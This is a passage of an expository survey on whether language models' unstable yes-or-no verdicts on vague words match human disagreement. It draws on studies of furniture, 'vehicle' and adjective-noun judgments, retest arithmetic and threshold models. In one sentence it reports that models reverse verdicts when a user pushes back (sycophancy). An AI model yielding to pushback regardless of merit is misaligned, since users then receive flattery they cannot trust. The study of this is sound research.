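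Few people write down whether a rug is furniture, so training text may not reflect what a survey would find. Later training can also narrow the range of answers. In the study of rule-breaking, some models gave the same response every time to some scenarios, even with settings adjusted to increase variety. But *VAQUUM* found that instruction-tuned models generally agreed better with people about vague quantity words than models without that tuning. The two findings are compatible, because a model can match people's typical judgment without matching the variety of their judgments.

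The argument for treating a model as one speaker is that all its runs start from the same weights, whereas people differ from one another in lasting ways. Hampton and Passanisi report earlier work by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou in which two people's typicality ratings correlated at between 0.3 and 0.6, while one person's ratings on two occasions correlated at about 0.8. In other research, people listed the members of a category on two occasions a week apart, and consistency was 0.69 within a person and 0.44 between people. People evidently keep their own versions of a concept, but runs of a model do not differ in this way before sampling begins.

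Repeating a single question cannot decide between these views because, as with Hampton's pooled curve for people, 66 per cent could come from one wavering speaker or from many settled ones. Distinguishing them requires several answers from the same source. If each run is a different speaker, the model should treat furniture as a broad category throughout one long conversation, or as a narrow one throughout, and may do the opposite in another. But the model's earlier answers remain in the prompt, so it may be consistent only because it is continuing the pattern, much as a person in a retest may repeat an answer she remembers.

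### How much people differ from each other and from themselves

For people, the retest experiments make it possible to separate lasting differences from chance. Suppose there were no lasting differences, so that everyone had the same chance of a yes on a given item and answered afresh each time. Call the item's non-modal share *m*. A person changes her answer if she gives the majority answer first and the minority answer second, or the other way round. Each has a probability of *m*(1 − *m*), so

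retest inconsistency = 2*m*(1 − *m*)

Since *m* is at most one half, 2(1 − *m*) is at least 1, so the retest inconsistency is at least *m*. If verdicts varied only by chance, people would contradict themselves at least as often as they depart from the majority.

People changed their answers less often than they departed from the most common answer. In the 1978 experiment, students changed 12 per cent of their answers, while 17 per cent of answers differed from the most common one. In the Chicago group that received no scenario, the figures were 10 and 19 per cent. People must therefore differ from each other in ways that last for at least a few weeks.

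The formula gives 28 per cent when *m* is 17 per cent, but this is only an upper limit for the average over many items. If people split evenly on about a third of the items and all agreed on the rest, the average non-modal share and the average inconsistency would both be 17 per cent. So chance alone would produce an average inconsistency between 17 and 28 per cent for the 1978 students. For the middling items in the Chicago experiment, where the non-modal share was about 35 per cent, it would produce between 35 and 46 per cent. The observed figure for those items was about 18 per cent, roughly half the lower limit.

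Small group sizes don't explain the gap. With only 20 or 30 people, whichever answer happens to be ahead counts as the modal answer, so the non-modal share tends to look smaller than it is. Memory could explain some of the gap, though the Chicago students would have had to remember 192 items for several weeks.

The table shows three invented populations in which 66 per cent of answers about an item are yes.

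| Population | Two people give different answers | One person changes on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone says yes 66% of the time | 45% | 45% |
| 66 in 100 always say yes, 34 always say no | 45% | 0% |
| 70 in 100 say yes 90% of the time, 30 say yes 10% of the time | 45% | 18% |

The bottom row is close to the Chicago figures for middling items, with 34 per cent of answers differing from the most common one and 18 per cent changing on retest. Other mixtures would also fit, but all would need people who lean in different directions and mostly stick to their leanings.

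A model with one fixed probability of saying yes can't match both the population's split and the rate at which a typical person contradicts herself. A model that says yes 90 per cent of the time changes its answer between two runs 18 per cent of the time, like one person from the bottom row. A model that says yes 66 per cent of the time matches the population's split but contradicts itself in 45 per cent of pairs of runs, far more often than a typical person does. A researcher who reports that a model flips at a human rate has to specify whether people disagree at that rate with themselves or with each other.

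### The same comparison for models

If each model counts as one speaker, a researcher can compare resampling flips with between-model disagreement in the same way. When one model answers yes with probability *p* and another with probability *q*, the chance that their answers differ exceeds the average of their own flip rates by (*p* − *q*)². For example, models that answer yes 90 and 50 per cent of the time will disagree half the time. Their own flip rates are 18 and 50 per cent, which average 34 per cent, and the 16-point difference equals 0.4². A set of models resembles people in this respect if its members disagree with each other on borderline items clearly more often than each changes its own answer when resampled.

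Temperature affects this comparison as well as the flip rates. If two models lean in opposite directions on the rug, each with a margin of 0.4, then at temperature 1 each flips in 48 per cent of pairs, and they disagree with each other in 52 per cent. At temperature 0.25, those figures become 28 and 72 per cent. The lasting difference between the models looks much larger, though only the temperature has changed, so a researcher should repeat the comparison at several temperatures.

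A lasting difference between models may also have nothing to do with the word. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models can judge what ordinary speakers would take legal language to mean. The models had to decide whether each of 138 scenarios was covered. Three models each gave a single verdict for all 138, and the paper compares such models to stopped clocks. Most people said "covered" in 84 of the scenarios and "not covered" in the other 54, so a model that always answered "covered" would agree with the majority 61 per cent of the time. Two such models with opposite answers would never flip and would always disagree. By the arithmetic above, they would show the largest possible lasting difference, though neither would be applying any standard to the cases. It makes sense to compare only models whose verdicts depend on the item, which would steadily give one answer about chairs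 and the opposite answer about cucumbers.

Shared training text could distort the result the other way. When asked to name a member of a category, models agreed with each other far more than people did. If their yes-or-no verdicts are just as similar, two models may disagree hardly more often than one model disagrees with itself when asked again. Each model might then waver over the rug as people do, without the models as a group having the stable differences of opinion found among people.

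## Whether unstable verdicts gather on borderline cases

People mostly reverse their category judgments on items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends. Researchers can count a language model's reversals to check whether it also changes its verdict on bookends and never on chairs. But that pattern would not establish that people and the language model are both responding to the vagueness of "furniture", because reversals can cluster on borderline items whatever causes them, as a simple model of a threshold shows.

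### What happens when a threshold shifts

Suppose a judge, human or machine, says yes to an item with probability Φ(*m*), where *m* is the item's margin. Φ is the normal cumulative function, the same bell-curve area that gave the chance of a yes in Hampton's curve for people. If something raises the judge's threshold by 0.5, every item's margin falls by 0.5.

| Margin before the shift | Chance of yes before | Chance of yes after | Fall in percentage points |
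|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 19 |
| 1 | 84% | 69% | 15 |
| 2 | 98% | 93% | 4 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.5 |

Under the same shift, the borderline item in the top row loses nearly 40 times as many points as the clear item in the bottom row. If the judge always gives the more likely answer, as a model does at temperature zero, the shift reverses the verdict on every item with a margin between 0 and 0.5, and on no others.

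The calculation gives the same result whatever moved the threshold. The judge may have adopted a stricter standard for what counts as furniture, which would be a matter of the word's meaning. But listing "no" before "yes" in the prompt could shift the margins by the same amount, which would flip the same items.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a related result for image classifiers. A disturbance can reverse the order of two answers only if it closes the whole gap between their scores, by lowering the leader's score, raising the rival's or both. The proof makes no assumption about the classifier or the kind of disturbance. The paper also warns that an experiment can't confirm the rule by finding no reversals when the disturbance is too small to close the gap, because the arithmetic already rules them out.

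This does not guarantee that flips will gather on low-margin items, because a disturbance that affects clear items much more than borderline ones could flip the clear ones first. If a disturbance is about equally strong for every item, a model's flips will gather where its own margins are small. But models resemble people in this respect only if those margins are small on the items over which people waver, which is not guaranteed and has to be tested by experiment.

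### Disturbances unrelated to the word

Experiments with several kinds of meaningless disturbance fit the threshold model well. Companies that run language models use shortcuts to speed them up, some of which should, in theory, leave the answers unchanged. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that 70 per cent of the flips from such shortcuts occurred in the 10 per cent of items with the smallest margins. The margin predicted flips equally well when the researchers restarted the system or reordered the requests. However, answer length alone predicted flips almost as well, probably because two runs have more places to diverge in a longer text.

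*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made small surface changes to French test questions. All six models changed their answers most often on the quarter of questions with the smallest margins, under both light and heavy editing. These questions had correct answers, so vagueness can't have caused much of the models' uncertainty.

*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) disturbed models that handle both images and text by adding irrelevant text to their prompts. The new margin was roughly *a* times the old one plus a constant *b*, so the boundary moved from 0 to −*b*/*a* on the original scale. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5, the boundary moves to 0.5, as in the table above. Flips were rarer when the original margin was larger, as the threshold model predicts.

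A strong disturbance also affects items that are not doubtful. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested models that compare two answers to a question and give the probability that each is better. They added cues that should not matter, such as a fake citation or a claim that most people prefer one of the answers. Most of these tests mainly flipped verdicts the model had been unsure of. But when they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent, so it reversed more than half of its correct verdicts.

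The other items in a prompt can also change a model's verdict, much as the colours a person has just seen can affect how she names the next one. In *Judged in Company* (2026), models judged items in batches of 25. When the researchers kept an item in its place and reordered the rest, 4 per cent of verdicts changed for items in first place, and 10 to 12 per cent for items in the other places tested. The researchers note that such rates depend on how many items lie near the threshold. The human average also depends on the mix of clear and doubtful items.

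The mix of clear and borderline items also determines where most flips occur. If a test contains nine clear items for every borderline one, and borderline items flip nine times as often, only half of all flips will be on borderline items. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found something similar when they replayed conversations in which a user pushes back against a model's verdict. The pushback had several times as large an effect near a model's boundary, but where the overall effect was greatest, about half of it came from items the model had been certain about. So it can be true that flips concentrate on borderline items even when many of them are on clear ones.

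### Whether models and people doubt the same things

An early comparison found little sign that unstable verdicts gather on borderline cases. *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme, 2021) used questions about photographs that depended on a vague word, such as "Is it sunny?" People answered on a slider from no to yes, and their average ratings changed gradually from one end to the other, with the borderline photographs in between. LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, put nearly all its probability on either yes or no, even for the borderline photographs. Text-only models did much the same when judging whether a definition was true. Resampling such a model would hardly ever change its answer, even on cases where people hesitated.

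Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers plotted the results. They ordered the photographs by human rating, which guaranteed that the human curve would rise smoothly but not that the model's would. But the ordering cannot explain why the model's scores were at the extremes.

LXMERT's accuracy on the "sunny" photographs in one dataset was nearly 100 per cent where ten people had all given the same answer, and about 70 per cent where at least one had disagreed. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because when people disagree about a photograph, no single answer matches all of them, so even a model with reasonable verdicts will seem less accurate.

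Recent models' doubts follow people's more closely. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked three models to write down a probability for each label that a text might receive. They measured how concentrated the probabilities were with the formula

concentration = 1 − H / log K

where H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and K is the number of labels. The result is 1 if the model puts everything on one label and 0 if it divides its probability equally.

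Wang and Li compared how concentrated each model's probabilities were with how well human annotators agreed. Five people had labelled each of 3,575 news sentences as factual, as the writer's opinion or as a mixture. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, people agreed more about the sentences on which the model's probabilities were more concentrated. For the third model, Qwen3-32B, the relationship was weaker and uneven. The pattern was less consistent for comments that might be hate speech, although for each model, people agreed most about the group of comments on which its probabilities were most concentrated.

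The models wrote these probabilities in their replies. The written probabilities may differ from the chance that a model would give each label if it had to choose one, so they are indirect evidence about where its verdicts would flip.

### Texts that divide people and models

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared language models' verdicts with their own. They took one yes-or-no classification from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a security matter, and drew 100 texts for each. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, and the three researchers labelled all the texts. The researchers are PhD students trained in political science, but they had no training in applying these codebooks (the written instructions for a classification).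 They did not discuss hard cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked.

Agreement among the three people varied widely by task. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, people averaged 0.61 with each other, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with people. In the other seven tasks, people averaged 0.28 with each other, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with people.

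The researchers then looked at individual texts. They set aside one coder at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed about it and ambiguous if they did not. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched the omitted coder on about 89 per cent of clear texts and 66 per cent of ambiguous ones. In the other tasks, the figures were 81 and 65 per cent.

This comparison has the same weakness as LXMERT's accuracy. If 60 per cent of people would say yes to a text, a model that always outputs yes will match a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time, even though its verdict never changes. The high agreement on clear texts is still useful, because it means the models were applying something close to the human standard.

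Disagreement among the models is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how predictable people are. It was measured as 2*p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the share of the 13 models that said yes. This index is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the tasks with higher human agreement, it averaged 0.075 on texts where all three people agreed and 0.250 on texts where they disagreed. In the other tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. These figures measure disagreement between models about whole texts, not how often one model changes its verdict on a single word.

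The three coders agreed on 1,005 texts and split on 395. Going by the averages above, about 45 per cent of all disagreement among the models was on texts where the coders agreed. Some of these texts may still have been borderline. If 80 per cent of people would say yes to a text, three coders will all give the same answer 52 per cent of the time.

The texts that divided people were also hard for different reasons. One was a speech describing climate change as a threat to the survival of the Maldives. Coders had to decide whether talk of survival is enough to make climate a security matter, which resembles criterial vagueness. Another, from the negative campaigning task, was a fragment of an exchange that began "this is the best I can do". The difficulty there was probably missing information, since a coder who could see the rest of the conversation might have had no trouble with it.

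The researchers tried to predict disagreement from six general features of the texts, including length, rare words and hedging. Only length was reliably related to disagreement among people, and none was reliably related to disagreement among models. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on how a passage relates to the rule the coder has to apply. That would be consistent with vagueness, though a passage can also fit a rule badly because the rule leaves something out.

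Lack of expertise does not seem to be the main problem. Five specialists each labelled 20 texts from one of two tasks, one on climate security and the other on fiscal policy in World Bank lending. They agreed with each other 93 per cent of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60 per cent of the time on those where the models agreed least.

The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Each worker labelled 20 texts from one task. The models had agreed most on half of these texts and least on the other half. The workers' disagreement index was 0.14 higher for the texts that divided the models, and 0.10 higher for those that divided the three researchers. Overall, though, the workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

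### A clearer codebook

Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, which was to decide whether a text about an international crisis concerned an adversary's domestic politics. The new codebook had clearer definitions, more explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the three researchers relabelled the same texts, their agreement (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed better with people, and several reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complicated for them.

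If people and models both agree more when given a clearer definition, that is better evidence of a shared cause than where their disagreements occur. A clearer definition doesn't change a model's random draws or make its arithmetic more precise, so some of the earlier disagreement in both must have come from the old definition.

The improvement among the three people may be inflated, since they wrote the revised codebook and had already seen the texts. The models had neither advantage. The crowd workers hadn't written the codebook either, and their disagreement index fell by 0.13 when they used the revised version. But their agreement with the researchers did not reliably improve, and this comparison covered only 20 texts.

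It is also unclear whether the revision reduced vagueness or filled a gap in the codebook. The researchers had based the original codebook on the description in a published article, which may have left out details that the article's author had in mind. The new rules may have supplied those details, or they may have drawn a line where the concept had none. The researchers warn that a rule such as coding every unclear case as "no" can raise agreement while making the measurement less valid.

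Either way, a codebook gives a judge more guidance than the scenarios in the Chicago experiment did. The revised codebook stated which qualities should count, while the scenarios stated only what a classification was for. People given those scenarios still reversed their answers about as often as before.

### One model's flips on clear and contested texts

A researcher has to run a model on the same texts repeatedly to find out whether its labels change where people disagree. Nakamura and colleagues ran each of the seven open-weight models in their set ten times on every text at temperature 1. The table shows the percentage of texts on which each model's label changed at least once.

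| Model | Texts on which people agreed | Texts on which people split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 12 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 2 |

The difference is statistically significant for the first three models but not for the other four. So the premise of the argument from location holds for some models but, on this evidence, not for all. Mistral 7B is the most interesting exception because it changed its labels fairly often, but hardly more often on the texts that divided people. Its instability seems to depend on something other than what makes people disagree.

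The test may be too weak to find a difference in the steadier models. Gemma 3 27B changed its label on only about nine of the texts that people agreed on and about eight of those they split on. If instruction tuning has made such a model overconfident, resampling will seldom change its label, even on a text where it is relatively uncertain.

The percentages in the table are not comparable with the human retest rates, because ten runs give many more chances for a change than two sessions. A model that answers yes 95 per cent of the time will give mixed answers in 40 per cent of ten-run batches, but any two of its runs will differ less than 10 per cent of the time. The measure also makes mild and severe instability look more alike than they are, since a model that answers yes half the time will almost always give mixed answers across ten runs.

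The researchers applied a stronger disturbance by building 64 versions of each prompt, including or omitting parts such as the role description or the classification rules. Six of the seven models, including both Gemma models, then gave significantly less consistent verdicts on the texts that divided people. Mistral 7B was again the exception. The threshold model would predict the Gemma results if those models had smaller margins on the divisive texts, but not small enough for sampling alone to flip many verdicts. However, some of the prompt changes affected more than wording, because removing the classification rules changes the task.

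Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, likewise found that some models contradicted themselves under rewording more often on contested items than on clear ones.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, provide evidence against unstable verdicts gathering on borderline cases. They had models judge whether an AI agent had complied with a written safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. They counted only the flips beyond those that occurred when they repeated the identical prompt. These extra flips were nearly as common on clear cases as on ambiguous ones, and different models mostly flipped on different cases. Rewording a policy may change how a model reads one rule, which could matter a great deal for a clear case under that rule and not at all for a borderline case outside it. The disturbance would then be stronger for some items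 than for others, whereas the threshold model assumes it is equally strong for all of them.

Counting only extra flips can also hide a concentration on borderline items. In the threshold model, two identical runs on an item at margin 0 differ half the time. If the threshold rises by 0.5 before the second run, they still differ half the time, so there are no extra flips. At margin 2, the same shift raises the rate of disagreement from 4.4 to 8.7 per cent. The clear item then shows more extra flips, although the borderline item flips far more often in total. This probably had little effect on Weng and colleagues' result, because they ran their models at temperature zero, where repeating a prompt seldom changed the verdict.

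When a verdict flips on a clear case, vagueness can't explain it, so the flip is easier to interpret than one on a borderline case. People sometimes flip on clear cases too, presumably through inattention. But when competent people agree on a verdict and a harmless rewording makes a model reverse it, the problem is in the model or the prompt, and defining the word more precisely is unlikely to fix it.

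## Whether a model's split of answers matches the split among people

Some models change their verdicts more often on texts that divide people than on texts that don't, but their verdicts could still split in different proportions from people's. To check this, a researcher needs to know what share of people accept each item. Several studies have used these shares for the word "vehicle".

Lawyers have argued about the word "vehicle" since 1958, when the philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. US courts often start from a term's ordinary meaning, which is what ordinary speakers would take it to mean. In 2020 the legal scholar Kevin Tobia published a survey that asked Americans recruited online whether each of 25 objects was a vehicle. Engel and McAdams (2024)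 reprint the results in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*.

Nearly everyone accepted trucks (97 per cent), cars and buses (both 95 per cent), and very few accepted crutches (5 per cent) or a baby carrier (8 per cent). Bicycles (67 per cent), wheelchairs (51), canoes (45), skateboards (32) and toy cars (30) fell in between. One of the 25 objects was simply "a vehicle", and 7 per cent of people denied that it was a vehicle, so some of the disagreement about the other objects must also come from slips and careless clicking.

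Tobia recruited 2,835 people for his largest experiment but divided them among ten words and four ways of presenting the task, which left about 70 for each combination. Later studies nonetheless describe the vehicle results as coming from all 2,835. The percentages that Engel and McAdams reprint all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 73. With so few people, a share near 50 per cent could easily be off by 11 points in either direction, so a model that comes within a few points of the 51 per cent for the wheelchair doesn't clearly disagree with people.

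### A hundred verdicts for each object

Engel and McAdams put the survey's question to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 times for each object. They set the temperature to 1, at which the model gives each answer about as often as its probabilities imply. The newer GPT-4 was more accurate, but Engel and McAdams worried that it had become so by giving less varied answers. If 51 per cent of speakers count a bicycle as a vehicle and 49 per cent don't, a model that always gives the most likely answer will answer yes every time, which hides how evenly speakers are split.

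GPT-3.5 had this fault too. It answered yes all 100 times for eleven objects and no all 100 times for three. The table compares some of its answers with people's.

| Object | People who said yes | GPT-3.5 answers that were yes |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 97% | 100% |
| Golf cart | 88% | 100% |
| Bicycle | 67% | 100% |
| Truck turned into a war memorial | 66% | 100% |
| Wheelchair | 51% | over 85% |
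| Toy car | 30% | over 85% |
| Drone | 19% | over 85% |
| Zip line | 10% | 0% |
| Crutches | 5% | 0% |

A few careless respondents may account for the whole difference on the truck, and on four other objects to which the model always said yes (cars, buses, automobiles and ambulances). Between 12 and 34 per cent of people rejected the remaining six objects that the model always accepted, which were golf carts, mopeds, helicopters, aeroplanes, bicycles and the memorial truck.

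A higher temperature would make the model's answers less uniform. A hundred yeses in a row suggest a probability of at least 97 per cent, and by the formula for two-way choices, a temperature of about 5 would lower 97 per cent to 67 per cent, the share of people who said yes to the bicycle. But no temperature would correct the answers on the toy car or the drone, because the model leans towards yes on both while most people say no, and raising the temperature moves a share towards 50 per cent but never past it. GPT-3.5 therefore varied too little on objects where it leaned the same way as most people, and it leaned the wrong way on a few others.

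Engel and McAdams next tried a simple form of step-by-step reasoning, asking the model to define "vehicle" and then classify the object under its own definition. This made the answers slightly more uniform, with twelve objects now getting a yes every time. The definitions varied from run to run. One described a vehicle as typically having wheels and some form of propulsion, while another accepted any movable object designed to transport people or goods. When people change their criterion for a category, some of their verdicts change with it, but the model's verdicts varied less with these changing definitions than with no definition.

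### Verdicts and predictions

In their third attempt, Engel and McAdams told the model that 2,835 people had answered the question and asked what percentage had said yes, instead of asking for its own verdict. Its replies ranged from 0 to 100, but for almost every object they averaged near the middle, so even trucks looked like borderline cases.

The fourth attempt replaced the percentages with seven phrases, from "(almost) none" through "about half of them" to "(almost) all". This worked much better, and the predictions came close to the survey results for the objects that most people accept, but were still too high for several that most people reject, including toy cars, drones and roller skates. Engel and McAdams suggest that words suit a language model better than numbers, much as people without mathematical training reason about quantities in rough categories.

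Since the first attempt, the wording of the scale had changed, and the model was now predicting other people's verdicts instead of giving its own. A prediction can differ from a verdict, since someone who is sure that a canoe is not a vehicle can still know that about half of people disagree with her. Likewise, a model could answer "about half of them" every time it is asked about canoes. Its prediction would match the survey, but its answer would never change, and its own verdict on canoes might always be no.

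An accurate prediction therefore shows that a model has learned something about where people disagree, but not that this information affects its own verdicts. GPT-3.5 mostly answered yes about the drone, though four in five people disagreed, and its verdicts overall matched the survey less closely than its predictions on the seven-phrase scale did. Apparently, some of what it had learned about people's disagreement did not affect its yes-or-no answers.

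Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, extended this kind of prediction by using GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to imitate the individual respondents who produced the averages. Kruse chose ten traits that might affect how someone understands "vehicle", such as age, education and vehicle ownership, and estimated how common each was among the online workers who take such surveys. A program generated 2,835 artificial respondents with those traits and sorted similar ones into groups of 25. GPT-4o received the typical traits of each group and predicted, on the same kind of seven-phrase scale, how many of the group's members would call the object a vehicle. Kruse ran this 50 times and found no significant difference from the survey.

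Kruse describes this as a simulation of 2,835 people, but no artificial respondent gives a verdict. GPT-4o makes one estimate for each group in each run, and with about 113 groups and 50 runs, each object's final figure averages more than 5,000 estimates. Kruse recommends averaging because it removes the noise of individual replies. Engel and McAdams's first test instead measured the model's changes of answer, since a mixture of yes and no was supposed to reflect a divided public. Because Kruse's method averages out that instability, even a perfect result would not show whether a model's unstable verdicts reflect human vagueness.

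### What the significance test can miss

Both studies used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to judge the match. It compares two sets of numbers, here the 25 shares from people and the 25 from the model, by counting how many in each set are above a given percentage. For example, no object in the survey has a share above 98%, but at least eleven do when GPT-3.5 gives its own verdicts. The test makes this comparison at every percentage and keeps the largest gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets had come from the same source, and researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

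The table gives the published p-values and the gaps that they imply for two sets of 25.

| How the researchers obtained the model's shares | p-value | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, own verdict | 0.0054 | 12 objects |
| GPT-3.5, definition and then verdict | 0.0018 | 13 objects |
| GPT-3.5, predicted percentage | 0.0019 | 13 objects |
| GPT-3.5, prediction in seven phrases | 0.28 | 7 objects |
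| GPT-4o, predictions for groups of people | 0.915 | 4 objects |

Kruse's gap is clearly the smallest. But with only 25 objects, p doesn't fall below 0.05 until the gap reaches ten, so even a gap of nine, more than a third of the list, would not be significant. Engel and McAdams acknowledge that their non-significant result does not prove that the two distributions are the same.

The test also ignores which share belongs to which object. A model that reversed the survey's list would give crutches the truck's 97 per cent, the truck the crutches' 5 per cent, and so on. Its 25 numbers would be the same as people's, so the largest gap would be zero and p would be 1, even though the model would be wrong by an average of about 60 percentage points per object.

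GPT-4o did not do this. Kruse also plots the predictions against the survey results for each object, and the two are close for nearly all 25 objects. That plot is much better evidence of a match than the p-value. An average error per object would have summarized the plot in one number that readers could compare with the error expected from a survey of 73 people.

Respondents' mistakes also complicate the comparison. Kruse's prompt included a hint that people who take online surveys vary in how much attention they pay. With that hint, a model may predict 95 per cent for cars instead of 100, which brings it closer to the survey for a reason unrelated to the meaning of "vehicle". Engel and McAdams's direct question contained no such hint. Part of the gap in the first row of the table therefore exists because some respondents mistakenly denied that a truck is a vehicle, while GPT-3.5 never did.

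### Tuned prompts and a published survey

*Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objects that Engel and McAdams adjusted their question until the answers fitted one set of data about one word. It adds that the fit was still poor for the wheelchair, the skateboard and the toy car. The post favours corpus linguistics, which studies how people use words in large collections of text, and says there is no reason to expect the adjusted question to work for any other word.

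This objection is serious because someone who tries four prompts and keeps the best will tend to overestimate how well it works. Part of that prompt's success may be luck with those 25 objects. Kruse also made other choices, including the ten traits, the size of the groups and the hint about attention, and they were tested only on the same objects.

To address worries about prompts, Kruse offers an online tool, the "ordinary meaning bot", which fixes the prompt and the temperature so that the parties to a lawsuit can't choose a version that favours them. Fixing the prompt doesn't show that it works for words other than "vehicle". That would take a test on words that played no part in designing it. The data for such a test exist, since Tobia's largest experiment also covered furniture, clothing, food, weapons and five other terms. There is some reason to doubt that the prompt would pass, because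 *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal language were unstable and matched human judgments poorly.

The models' training text might also have included the survey results, since Tobia's article appeared in 2020 and later writing could have repeated them. Engel and McAdams's prompt mentioned the 2,835 participants, an unusual number that might help a model recall the study. Kruse concedes that this can't be ruled out but argues that it can't explain the whole match. Engel and McAdams asked for the overall shares, which the article contains, while Kruse asked about particular kinds of people, for whom there are no published figures. If the models were only reproducing the survey results, Engel and McAdams's method should have matched the survey better than Kruse's did, but it matched worse.

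The two studies used different models, which weakens the argument. GPT-4o's training data may have included more discussion of the survey than GPT-3.5's, or GPT-4o may be better at recalling it. The poor results from the percentage prompt are stronger evidence against memorisation, at least for GPT-3.5. A model that had memorised a list of percentages should do best when asked for a percentage, but this was one of the prompts on which GPT-3.5 did worst.

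Other critics doubt the survey itself. Lee and Mouritsen argue that surveys give no privileged access to people's linguistic competence, and that Tobia's question left out the context in which a word appears. Engel and McAdams reply that laypeople, law students and judges gave very similar answers, and that other methods have since reproduced the basic order of the objects. The dispute matters a great deal to a judge interpreting a statute, but less for comparing a model with people, because that comparison needs only a record of how people answer, which the survey provides.

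### Fake watches and homemade cats

Better evidence about models' own verdicts comes from *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024), which uses a question that people can answer about things they have never heard of. For each of 798 adjective-noun pairs, the researchers asked whether the thing is still what the noun names, for example whether a fake watch is still a watch. People chose one of five answers, from "definitely not" through "unsure" to "definitely yes". For the models, the researchers calculated the probability of each answer, which gives each model's split without repeated sampling.

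They compared the two splits with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the split among people, Q is the model's and H is again entropy, then

divergence = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in bits, is 0 when the two splits are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose a model always answers yes to a yes-or-no question. If 90 per cent of people also say yes, the divergence is 0.05, but if people are evenly divided, it is 0.31. A model that never varies its answer is therefore penalised much more on divisive cases than on clear ones.

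Llama 3 70B, the best model overall, had a divergence below 0.25 on 75 per cent of the pairs, which the researchers count as reasonably human-like. Much of this success came from easy pairs. With adjectives such as "useful", which rarely stop a thing from being what it is, its average divergence was 0.08. With adjectives such as "fake" and "counterfeit", where people often disagree, the average was 0.26. Giving all five answers an equal chance would have scored 0.20 on those pairs, so the model did worse than this baseline on the adjectives that cause most of the doubt.

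Llama 3 chose "definitely yes" too often for these pairs and hardly ever used "unsure". Across the whole set, its fit got worse as people's answers became more varied. "Homemade cat" is an extreme case. People's answers were spread evenly over the four options below "definitely yes", presumably because many of them pictured a toy. The model put nearly all its probability on "definitely yes", so the divergence was 1.00. Most of the instruction-tuned models also answered "definitely yes" when asked whether artificial intelligence is still intelligence, while people tended to prefer "probably yes".

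Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the successes. The human ratings were unpublished when the models were trained, and 180 of the pairs never occur in a large collection of web text used as a stand-in for the models' training data. Llama 3 matched people's answers on these new pairs about as well as on the common ones.

Ross and colleagues suspected that people disagree partly because they imagine different things. A fake crowd might consist of paid actors, who are still a crowd, or of mannequins, which aren't. They therefore had Llama 3 write twelve short stories about each pair, each standing in for a different reader, and then judge the thing described in each story. This improved the match for "homemade cat", lowering the divergence to 0.33, because the model now wrote about knitted and cardboard cats. It also helped with "fake leg", because many of the stories were about artificial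 limbs. Overall, though, the match got worse, with only 61 per cent of pairs counting as human-like.

The stories also give a reason to doubt that the split among people reflects only vagueness. If one person is thinking of actors and another of mannequins, they may disagree because the question lacks context, as Braisby and Franks argued about category judgments in general. In a related experiment, short descriptions settled most people's answers about pairs like this one. A model that matched the original split perfectly would then be reproducing the effects of an incomplete question as well as a vague noun.

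### Whether models vary too little

Engel and McAdams's worry about GPT-4 may apply to instruction-tuned models in general. The results for Llama 3 support this, as do those of Nakamura and colleagues, who found that four of their seven open-weight models seldom changed a label over ten runs, even on texts that divided people. That is far too little variation to estimate how opinion divides in a population from repeated runs of a single model.

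In *Conceptual Vagueness in Human and LLM Representations*, Wang, Janowicz and colleagues (2026) had people and language models classify articles about migration as concerning long-distance or short-distance moves. The articles mostly did not use the words "long" or "short", and no agreed distance separates the two. People agreed with each other only moderately, and the models' outputs varied about as much, with no stable boundary between long and short.

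Similar amounts of variation could come from different articles. Wang and colleagues also trace part of the disagreement to whether a reader noticed indirect clues about distance. That part does not come from the vagueness of "long", because a reader could miss a clue even if the category were perfectly precise.

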